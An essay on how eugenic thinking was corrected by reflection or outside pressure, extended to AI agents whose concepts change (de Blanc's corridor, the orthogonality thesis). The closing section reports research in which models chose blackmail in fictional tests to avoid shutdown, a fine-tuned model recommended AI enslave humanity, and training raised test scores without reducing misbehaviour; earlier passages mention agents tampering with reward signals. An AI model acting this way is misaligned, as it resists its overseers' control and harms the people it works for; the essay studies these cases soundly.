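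Macklin was right that the word "dignity" often hides disagreement. Both supporters and opponents of assisted dying appeal to it, and neither side can win the argument by repeating it. But appealing to autonomy is not enough either. If nurses dressed a man with advanced dementia as a clown and laughed at him, most people would say that they wronged him, even if they overrode no choice of his, he did not notice the insult, and he had no relatives to offend. Macklin could reply that the nurses failed to respect him as a person, but then "person" has to include someone who can no longer reason or choose, and the term needs as much explanation as "dignity."

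The historian Samuel Moyn raised a different objection in *Christian Human Rights* (2015), arguing that dignity became a leading political idea in the late 1930s and 1940s largely through Christians, especially Catholics, who used it against both communism and liberal individualism. Ireland's 1937 constitution included the dignity of the individual in a preamble that opens by invoking the Holy Trinity, and Pope Pius XII made the dignity of the human person a theme of his 1942 Christmas broadcast. If Moyn is right, the postwar language still rested on the belief that human beings exist for a purpose, and the drafters had removed only the most obvious signs of that belief.

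The records partly support Moyn. Maritain, Malik and Romulo understood human rights in terms of natural law. In January 1949 Malik told a Canadian audience that the committee had dropped "by nature" on the tacit understanding that "endowed" already meant the same thing. According to Pallares-Yabur, Malik concluded that there was still "ample room" to read natural law into the Declaration.

But there was as much room for other readings, as Chang had wanted. Chang had been active in Christian student groups in his youth and later became an agnostic, and Cassin was a secular Jew. The language wasn't only Christian either. The German constitution of 1919, which Social Democrats had voted for, required an economic order that would secure a life worthy of a human being for everyone. Moyn's history explains why many people found the word "dignity" persuasive in 1948, but it doesn't show that the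 value depends on their reasons. A nurse who has never heard of natural law can still see what is wrong with dressing a helpless man as a clown.

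## Could reflection alone have corrected the error?

Most eugenicists would have seen that it was wrong to laugh at a helpless man. Many were conscientious people who thought hard about what they owed to future generations, and they still supported sterilizing strangers by force. They might have found their mistake by thinking harder, or someone else may have had to stop them.

Internal reflection is when people revise a view because they find it conflicts with their other beliefs and values. A surgeon who sterilizes girls and tells them he is removing an appendix might realize he would be furious if a colleague did this to his own daughter. Social correction is when other people, institutions or events force the revision. The same surgeon might stop because a patient sues him, a newspaper prints her story or parliament repeals the law. New evidence can contribute to both, since he may read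 a study and draw his own conclusions, or hear a lawyer quote it against him in court.

### Buchanan on trusted experts

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007) that many supporters of coercive eugenics did consider individual rights, but discounted them because of false beliefs that supposed experts had taught them. His argument challenges the common explanation that eugenicists put the good of society above individual rights. If that explanation were right, they would have needed better moral principles, and reflection might have supplied them.

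A legislator in 1925 might have believed that feeble-mindedness was hereditary, was spreading fast and caused most crime. He would then have seen sterilization as a kind of quarantine, and if he had checked whether it was consistent with his other values, he might have found nothing wrong. His mistakes would have been factual, and he would have learned them from doctors and professors whom he reasonably trusted on other subjects. By the late 1920s, several hundred American colleges taught eugenics.

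Buchanan concluded that ethics must also study how institutions spread true and false beliefs, a subject he calls social moral epistemology. In a later article, *Philosophy and public policy* (2009), he criticized philosophers who advise governments, saying they neglect how false factual beliefs can subvert morality. On this view, rules against conflicts of interest and better ways of telling real experts from false ones may prevent more wrongdoing than lessons in moral theory.

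In an online discussion of the 2007 article, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar objected that Buchanan had not shown that such measures would work better than ordinary academic debate. Whoever decides which research is dangerous enough to need extra scrutiny may also be biased. One reviewer might be suspicious of studies of race and intelligence, and another of studies that favor socialism.

The history gives each of them some support. David Heron exposed the flaws in the American pedigrees in 1913, but it made little difference, so the freedom to publish criticism was not enough. An ordinary safeguard, such as an honest lawyer, might have saved Carrie Buck. The lawyer could have shown the court her school record and asked how a social worker could tell that Buck's seven-month-old baby was feeble-minded.

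Another objection is that Buchanan makes the eugenicists look too innocent. Honest mistakes about heredity should sometimes have counted against the rich, but theirs nearly always counted against the poor. Some of the experts may also have known better. *Simple Liars, Damned Liars, Davenport the Expert, and Scientific Critics of Eugenics* (Thomas Matthew Morgan, 2024) compares Charles Davenport with his friend T. H. Morgan, the fruit fly geneticist, and concludes that they understood science in much the same way. In January 1915 T. H. Morgan wrote to Davenport to complain about "reckless statements" in the Journal of Heredity. Davenport published his pedigrees of pellagra the following year. If the comparison is right, Buchanan's account explains the public, who had to rely on experts, better than it explains the experts.

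### Anderson on power

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, draws a different explanation for convenient mistakes from the abolition of slavery. Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, quotes Anderson's claim that unaccountable power over others "makes people morally blind." When a moral principle conflicts with what powerful people want, they tend to bend the principle or the facts, often without noticing.

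One of Anderson's examples is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery and believed in universal human rights. But he wanted emancipation to be gradual, because he imagined that slaves who were freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that masters, who had robbed, raped and murdered slaves, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Condorcet's principle was sound, but he lived far from the slaves and in much greater comfort, and he invented facts that led him to put off applying it.

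Anderson thinks that the oppressed must therefore take part in the argument through actions the powerful cannot ignore, such as protests, boycotts or rebellion. These actions also give the powerful information. White abolitionists often asked for pity for the slaves, whereas Black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights. Slaves who freed themselves or served as soldiers disproved the claim that they were unfit for freedom.

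The argument continued after emancipation. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats the new societies of Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments, and argues that experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps design and interpret them. When former slaves grew food for their families instead of working long hours on sugar, many whites concluded that they were lazy, even though these same whites admired independence and thought a free man should be his own boss.

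Anderson's theory also suggests how to tell moral progress from mere change without assuming that our own values are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process that led to the change. If a society changed its norms after reducing its biases or trying out a new way of living, we have some reason to trust the result.

Eugenics fits this account well. The people who designed the programs counted themselves among the fit and seldom met inmates as equals. Leilani Muir and the Japanese plaintiffs told the courts what sterilization had done to their lives, something officials had shown little interest in learning.

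### Objections to Anderson

Tam accepts that power distorts moral reasoning but doubts that this explains Anderson's main British example, the campaign of 1787 to 1807 against the slave trade. Most of the campaigners were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote influential books, but they were a small minority and did not take part as equals. Tam also argues that the British public knew slavery was wrong long before the campaign. Defenders of the trade in Parliament avoided moral questions and talked about the economy.

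Tam thinks the obstacle was a social norm, a rule that members of a group follow because they expect it of one another. Many parents in imperial China knew that binding their daughters' feet was cruel but did it anyway. On this view, the abolitionists succeeded by convincing Britons that the slave trade dishonored the nation.

The historian Christopher Brown's work supports the idea that knowing slavery was wrong was not enough to end it. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown finds that people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but that no lasting movement against it arose before the eighteenth century. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says the American Revolution created the conditions for the British movement. Americans and Britons had begun to blame each other for slavery, which made it a matter of national reputation.

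The Genetical Society's vote at Down House in 1934 looks like the kind of case Tam describes. J. B. S. Haldane knew that the Nazis were wrong about heredity but feared splitting the Society, and more reflection on heredity would not have removed that fear.

Another difficulty for Anderson is that some victims, such as infants and people with very severe disabilities, cannot protest, yet the law in many countries now protects them. Challenges can evidently come from people who speak for the victims. Bishop von Galen's sermon embarrassed the German government, though he was not a patient himself. Such people may also get things wrong. Hyacinth Morgan, for example, defended working-class patients against sterilization in the House of Commons but recommended locking them up instead.

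Pressure can also lead people into error. Eugenics was a social movement, with pamphlets, lobbyists and public meetings. In 1948 the Soviet government forced geneticists to renounce Mendel in favor of a version of Lamarckian inheritance. Anderson could reply that neither movement gave the people it harmed an equal voice. This is true, but it means her theory supports a particular kind of pressure, which people need some judgement to recognize.

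### Haldane's partial change

The leading geneticists J. B. S. Haldane, H. J. Muller and R. A. Fisher all supported some form of eugenics, and all lived to see what the Nazis did in its name.

Haldane joined the council of Oxford's new eugenics society as a student in 1913. Aylward and colleagues report that in a 1924 essay Haldane praised eugenicists for persuading intelligent people to have more children, but criticized those who opposed helping the children of the poor. He called this opposition "a curious policy to combat evils due to economic inequality by perpetuating that inequality." This is a clear example of internal reflection, because Haldane found that the eugenicists' methods conflicted with their own aim.

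Events then made him more hostile. He visited the United States in 1932 and met eugenicists who were openly prejudiced about race and class, and he reportedly refused to attend their international congress in New York. The next year he spent time with Nazi intellectuals, and warned students in London that such people thought discussion with non-Aryans was a waste of time.

Lionel Penrose's research also affected Haldane, who wrote in a 1949 preface to a book by Penrose that the discovery of genetic causes for some mental disabilities had led to exaggerated hopes of eugenic improvement. He added that successful treatments had led to other, equally exaggerated hopes, and that both sides had underestimated how complex the problem was.

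He never gave up the idea that science might guide human evolution. In an essay published in 1963, the year before he died, he looked forward to cloning people of proven ability. Evidence had made him more cautious about what eugenics could achieve, and events had made him more suspicious of its supporters. His doubts about class prejudice came before both, so neither can have caused them.

### Muller's reformed eugenics

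Muller, an American who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, did attend the New York congress. He told the eugenicists that their program could not work in such an unequal society, because nobody could tell whether genes or circumstances made poor people do badly. He then worked in Berlin, where he saw the Nazis take power, and moved to the Soviet Union.

In *Out of the Night* (1935), Muller proposed that women could choose to have children by artificial insemination, using the sperm of outstanding men. In 1936 he recommended the plan to Stalin, who disliked it. The Soviet police were arresting geneticists Muller knew, and he left the country the following year.

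Muller signed the Geneticists' Manifesto in 1939, and after the war he refused to recommend Otmar von Verschuer, a German geneticist who had worked with the Nazis. According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Muller respected Verschuer's research on twins but cited his Nazi associations. Yet in the 1960s Muller was still campaigning for sperm banks where couples could choose a distinguished donor. He had suggested Lenin and Marx as fathers in 1935, but later dropped them from his examples.

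What Muller saw in Germany, America and the Soviet Union strengthened his opposition to compulsion and to prejudice about class and race, but it did not change his goal, because he could blame each failure on the society where it happened. He had some reason to persist, since a couple who choose a sperm donor wrong nobody in the way Virginia wronged Carrie Buck. But the change in his list should have worried him, because if his idea of the best human beings depended so much on his politics, future generations might not thank him for it.

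### Fisher's letter for von Verschuer

Fisher first wrote to Verschuer in 1938, and Verschuer visited London in June 1939. In 1947 Verschuer was trying to become a professor in Frankfurt and asked many foreign scientists for references. Fisher offered him "something in the nature of a certificate of character."

In the reference, Fisher told the dean of the medical faculty that it was Verschuer's misfortune, rather than his fault, that racial theory was part of Nazi ideology. Fisher was sure the Nazis had wanted to improve the German population by "the elimination of manifest defectives," and he did not doubt that Verschuer had supported this, "as I should have done." In February 1948 he wrote to Verschuer that he believed the attacks on him had no substantial basis.

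*The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, whose lead author was once Fisher's student, defends him against the charge that he meant killing or forced sterilization, noting that he had always said sterilization should be voluntary. The defense is convincing about killing, because Fisher had used the same word, "elimination," in the title of his 1924 article "The Elimination of Mental Defect," which was about preventing births. It is less convincing about force, because the German law of 1933 was compulsory and had never been secret. Even on the kindest reading, Fisher approved of that law's purpose and said nothing against its methods.

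According to the article, few people yet knew how closely Verschuer had worked with his former student Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor. Richard Goldschmidt, a geneticist who had lost his post in Germany because he was Jewish, also praised Verschuer. These facts make it easier to understand why Fisher helped a colleague, but not why he volunteered his support for eliminating "defectives."

Fisher took evidence seriously. He criticized a study of pauper families in East London because it had no control group and could not separate heredity from environment. Penrose's research also influenced him. He largely stopped campaigning for sterilization after the mid-1930s, and in 1941 he left the Eugenics Society's council after complaining that its leaders ignored scientific advice.

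But Fisher could also turn an objection into support for his theory. Critics said that class differences reflected unequal opportunities. In a 1930 letter, he wrote that the more fully a country gave talented people equal opportunities, the more surely its classes would come to differ genetically. Someone who already believes that class reflects inherited ability in an unequal society, and that equality would strengthen the link, will find little in either society to change his mind.

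No one put much pressure on him either. He held a chair at Cambridge from 1943 to 1957 and received a knighthood in 1952. His career shows that evidence can do little to change a person's aim, but it is a poor test of what determined opposition would have done.

Haldane and Fisher understood the mathematics of selection equally well, and their politics predict their reactions better than the evidence they had seen does. All three men changed their beliefs about methods, causes or allies but kept some version of the original hope. But three famous scientists are a small sample, and people who quietly lost interest in eugenics would have left fewer records.

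### The case for reflection

Protest works only if the people who hear it already care about something it appeals to. Von Galen could count on his congregation to know the commandment against killing. Albertans could see at once that it was unfair to limit the compensation of people like Leilani Muir. A population that had fully accepted fitness as the measure of human worth might have heard about the same events and felt nothing. Anderson accepts part of this point, arguing in an article on the epistemology of justice that moral sentiments are vital for correcting the biases that support unjust institutions.

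Somebody also has to think of an objection before others can use it. T. H. Huxley was a celebrated scientist when he argued in 1893 that the fittest are not necessarily the best, and nobody had forced him to say so. Darwin refused to neglect the weak although he thought helping them did biological harm. T. H. Morgan had nothing to gain by criticizing a friend's work.

Even so, Huxley reasoned less well about race. In an 1865 essay he welcomed the end of American slavery but insisted that Black people were naturally less intelligent than white people and could not compete with them. He was right about slavery but wrong about what Black people could do. Anderson would expect this kind of mistake, since few of his readers could contradict him from experience.

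Good reasoning can also fail to spread. T. H. Morgan criticized eugenics for years, but one thesis finds that he had little influence on eugenicists. Penrose had more, partly because he had an institution to work with. In the early 1950s, the Eugenics Society's leaders complained that his pronouncements were "just about our most serious problem." He removed the word "eugenics" from the title of the journal *Annals of Eugenics* in 1954. By 1963 he had also removed it from his department's name, despite protests from administrators who worried about the terms of Francis Galton's bequest.

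### Can the two routes be separated?

The difference between correcting beliefs and correcting conduct is clearest when people don't act on what they believe. Public anger may have made the Nazis kill patients less openly after August 1941, but it did not change their beliefs. Many of the Britons Tam describes believed for years that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it.

It is much harder to say what changed a particular person's mind. The psychologist Carl Brigham disowned his own study of immigrants' intelligence in 1930. Nobody compelled him to, but critics had been pointing out the problem for years, and he might never have looked for it alone. Most reflection uses facts and arguments that come from other people, and most criticism has no effect until someone thinks about it. Some kinds of evidence can still show which mattered more:

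| Evidence | Suggests reflection | Suggests outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Private letters and notes | Doubts appear before public criticism does | The old opinion survives a public retraction |
| What the person gives up | Everything that the new argument undermines | Only what critics attack, or only its name |
| What happens once the pressure ends | The new view lasts | The old conduct returns |

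Penrose and Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American Eugenics Society, both avoided the word "eugenics," but for different reasons. From early in his time as professor, Penrose disliked using notepaper with "Department of Eugenics" on it, and he changed the department's research as well as its name. Osborn wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals were most likely to be reached under another name, and his society changed its name a few years later.

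For whole societies, the best evidence would come from places where the facts were public long before anyone protested, as in Sweden. Long before Maciej Zaremba's articles appeared, most Swedes believed in individual rights and could have worked out that the victims of sterilization deserved compensation. The articles made people apply the values they already had to something their own government had done, without presenting new findings about heredity or promoting new values.

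## What the episode implies for artificial agents whose concepts change

Zaremba's Swedish readers still had the concepts their values referred to, such as patients and consent. An artificial agent in an ontological crisis no longer has the concepts its goal referred to, so it or its builders must work out what that goal now means.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal across such a change. He represented the goal as a utility function, *U*, which gives each state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. *U* covers only states in the old ontology. The method therefore looks for a map, φ (phi), that matches each state in the new ontology with a state in the old one. The agent values a new state *s* as much as it valued the old counterpart:

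new utility of *s* = *U*(φ(*s*))

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

A person would say at once that the agent should still go to the right end, but de Blanc wanted a procedure that finds this answer by itself. He looked for the φ that makes the two models predict alike. One can translate a cell from the five-cell model into the four-cell model, predict there what a step to the right will do, and translate the result back. This should be close to what the five-cell model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction. Matching cells should also look alike to the agent. De Blanc added up the mismatches using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard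 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

A computer program then started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. It got stuck at several different maps, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. In that map, the new end cells match the old end cells, and the new middle cell matches the old second and third cells with a probability of about one half each. Where a match is uncertain, the agent averages the old values.

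| Cell in the new corridor | Match in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map preserves De Blanc's own goal perfectly, but it can mistranslate the different goal in the last column. The third cell from the left was next to the right end in the old corridor, but it isn't in the new one. The map favors the cell that is now next to the right end, because a single step from there still leads to an end that the agent can see. But if the programmer chose the third cell because there was a power socket three cells from the left wall, the agent should stand in the middle.

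De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

### Why human worth is harder to translate

By analogy, human worth resembles the third cell more than the right end, although Darwin's readers had no utility function and calculated no map. Many Europeans before Darwin believed that beings made in God's image, beings with rational souls and children of human parents were the same group, so it made no practical difference which description they used to say who had worth. Darwin's theory gave people reasons to separate the descriptions. Someone who wanted to keep the value could now attach it to every member of the species, to everyone who can reason, or to every creature that can suffer. All three groups include Darwin, but not all three include chimpanzees or people like Sesha Kittay, who has severe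 cognitive disabilities.

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on giving goals to advanced AI, describes a similar problem for a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The machine then discovers protons and neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six of each, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons, which makes it slightly heavier without changing the chemical bonds it forms. An exact physical description of this difference doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is worth making, so translating the old goal into the new concepts is partly a value judgement. The tutorial compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, when the real question is how much people should care about chimpanzees.

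Better predictions do not remove the need for that judgement. De Blanc's method does not use *U* to choose φ, so it would pick the same map whether the agent loved the right end or hated it. An economist might forecast people's earnings very well from their health, schooling and parents' income, with a model that includes nothing about whether a person can be humiliated. A legislator who treated this model as a complete picture of human beings would lose much of what human worth had meant, and the forecasts would not reveal the loss because they would still be accurate.

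Averaging is also more dangerous with people than with places. Nobody minds if the middle of a corridor is worth half as much as the cell beside it. But an agent that maps "person" to a list of mental abilities could assign half a person's worth to someone with half the abilities. Eugenicists often graded people this way, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rejects it.

### The argument against the orthogonality thesis

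In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could want only to make paperclips, and becoming more intelligent would not lead it to care about people.

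Changes of ontology suggest an objection:

1. An agent's goals refer to things in its ontology.
2. Capable agents revise their ontologies as they learn.
3. Each revision forces the agent to reinterpret its goals.
4. Fixed, arbitrary goals are therefore unstable in capable agents.

The first premise has exceptions. De Blanc noted that an agent whose goal concerns only its own sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, avoids the crisis because those inputs stay the same. He found this unsatisfactory because builders want an agent to change the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with the signal.

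The second premise has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an accurate model of the environment can be recovered from the behavior of an agent that is good enough at pursuing many different goals. Such an agent has a world model to revise, though it may never replace the model's basic concepts.

William Gillis developed the objection in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016). Gillis was impressed by how well most people cope with great changes in their view of the world, and attributed this to the untidiness of human minds. Someone thinks about disturbing news before breakfast, again after a good meal, and again while imagining what a friend would say. Each time they are a slightly different self with a different reaction, and these reactions then blend. People cope with the news because their values can shift a little in the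 process.

Gillis then argued that if this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind that can do pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. He thought a machine too rigid to give up paperclips would also be too rigid to make the discoveries that would let it overpower humanity. The argument's premise is weak, because the fact that human minds cope this way does not show that every mind must.

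Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that goals change, not that they improve. Gillis admitted that a dangerous machine might first drift to a goal that is "weirdly alien." A machine that stops caring about paperclips may start caring about loops of any metal, which would be no better for the people in its way. To conclude that intelligent machines become kind, one would also need the premise that a more accurate picture of the world leads to better values.

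### Faithful translation

One reply is that a sensible agent can reinterpret its goal without changing it in any way that matters. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes hypothetical people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because there is "really" no heat, or they could conclude that they have learned what heat is and go on preferring summer to winter. The article recommends the second response as the default whenever something people value turns out to be made of something else.

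This works well for heat because the moving particles do everything that heat did, such as melting ice. The right approach would be less clear if people had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers as a kind of warmth. The article concedes that such cases need a more complicated rescue, and that consistency alone is not a reason to keep a value, since a person who has stopped caring about warmth altogether is also consistent.

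Another reply is that an agent has a strong reason to protect its goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want the murders that would follow. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that if an agent foresees the effects of modifying itself, and judges its future by its present utility function, its best plan leaves its goal essentially intact.

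But in their model the utility function depends only on the agent's actions and sensory inputs, which survive a change of ontology. Gandhi also knows what the pill does and what a murder is. An agent in an ontological crisis may want to protect its goal but not know which new goal would count as the same one. Many eugenicists were in a similar position, since they thought compassion required sterilization once people understood heredity.

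Whether a general method of faithful translation exists is an open question. Jessica Taylor doubts it in *The obliqueness thesis* (2024). A perfect translation would need a new theory that agrees with the old one and only adds detail. Taylor thinks major changes in physics have not been like this, and that some distortion is therefore necessary. An agent could look for the translation that distorts least, but Taylor argues that the choice of how to measure distortion is more like a preference than a requirement of reason. The computer scientist Wei Dai answered that the lack of a good method so far is only weak evidence that none is possible. Both points seem right, and until someone finds such a method, nobody can assume that a capable agent will have one.

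### Possible goals and stable goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones last. Bostrom allowed for this limit, remarking that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Gillis's argument does not refute these claims.

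It does threaten a stronger version. Yudkowsky distinguishes the claim that such agents can exist from the stronger claim that they involve no special difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He accepts that if an agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept pursuing paperclips, this would count against the stronger claim. Repeated changes of ontology could cause such trouble.

The distinction matters because people who worry about AI need to know what is likely as well as what is possible. If arbitrary goals are unstable, engineers have less reason to fear that a machine will pursue paperclips forever, but also less reason to trust that a machine with good goals will keep them.

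### What the history supports

The decades after Darwin only partly support the first premise, because most of his readers had lost a justification for their values, while the people they valued still existed.

Wei Dai would call this a mild ontological crisis at most. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai imagined a robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The new model contains no coins, so the robot's software crashes. Someone who stops believing in God, by contrast, removes God from their model of the world but keeps themselves, other people and ordinary matter, and none of those concepts need translating.

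A commenter on Dai's post gave a reason to think that even this small change can have large effects. Suppose a man has always put avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else. This settled nearly every question, so he has never had to weigh his lesser concerns against one another. Once the overriding concern disappears, all his decisions depend on the lesser ones. Similarly, a Victorian who had treated God's commands as final might never have asked how much harm to living people was justified for the sake of future generations' health.

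The history strongly supports the second premise, since most naturalists came to accept evolution within about twenty years of the *Origin*.

The evidence for the third premise is weaker, because many people accepted Darwin's theory and went on treating their neighbors as before. Dai thinks people usually avoid a full crisis by keeping their everyday picture of the world and using the new science only when they need it, much as someone can learn that apples are made of atoms and go on eating them. Others, like Sumner, had values that never depended on the theory.

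The conclusion that goals are unstable also looks too strong, since Fisher and Muller kept their eugenic hopes through decades of new genetics. But their understanding of genes changed much less than the robot's understanding of coins did, so their case is evidence only that aims can survive new findings, not a complete change of concepts.

The history most undermines the hope that better science brings better values. Natural selection was a real discovery, but some people who accepted it came to value disabled people less than their parents had, while others extended their sympathy to animals. The same improvement in knowledge came before both changes, so it cannot by itself explain why some people's values improved and others' got worse.

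### Many people, slow change and outside checks

Several things that limited the damage after Darwin might be missing when an artificial agent changes its concepts. One is that millions of people reinterpreted human worth in different ways. Chesterton and Galton could read the same theory of heredity and reach opposite conclusions about the law. But a company might run thousands of copies of one AI system, and if the system translated its goal badly into its new concepts, every copy would make the same mistake.

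People also kept feelings that conflicted with their theories, such as Darwin's sympathy for the weak. Arbital suggests that humans may be lucky that they cannot rewrite their own minds. A person who has argued himself out of a value still feels drawn to it, and may one day reject the argument as a result. An agent that can edit itself might delete the value, and would then no longer have the feeling that could lead it to reconsider.

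The change was also slow. Nearly half a century passed between the *Origin* and Indiana's sterilization law, which gave T. H. Huxley and others time to publish objections. The prankster in Dai's example, by contrast, replaces the robot's physics in a moment.

Finally, judges, members of parliament, bishops and patients could interfere with a eugenic program from outside. *Ontology identification* considers having an AI system ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal. But the system's concept of a programmer might also have changed. If it had learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms, and its new physics contained only quantum fields, it might not know whom to ask.

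Some differences make machines less dangerous. Engineers can test a system on thousands of borderline cases before anyone relies on it, and can restore an earlier version if the results are bad. Britain had no comparable way to try out the Mental Deficiency Act before it affected real people.

### Language models in new situations

Today's language models learn about the world and human values from the same text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them. Training favors answers that satisfy users, which usually have to be both correct and good, so the models do not learn knowledge separately from values.

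This may describe what ordinary training tends to produce, but a small amount of later training can change how a model behaves without removing most of what it knows. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, and some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. It could still write fluently and answer questions.

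Good behavior can spread beyond the situations used in training too, though not always. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of correcting this. Training a Claude model on about 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which an AI declined to do anything wrong, reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent.

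They then tried training on conversations in which a person faces a moral dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the tests, because the AI did not face the dilemma itself. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Training on the test-like examples had improved test scores without reducing misbehavior in separate audits.

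The results suggest that a model applies a value more widely when training includes reasons for it. They give only limited support for grounding human worth in explicit reasons, because the reasons used were ones Anthropic wanted the model to keep, and the experiments did not remove one to check whether the behavior survived. Kutasov and colleagues did find that one model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct depended on a morally irrelevant detail.

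The model already had concepts for the engineers, threats and blackmail in these unfamiliar situations, so none of this is a change of ontology. In a closer test, researchers would teach a model to protect a certain kind of being, then teach it a science that divides the world differently, leaving the original category without clear members. They could then present borderline cases to see which beings the model still protected, and whether it treated the choice as settled or asked for help.
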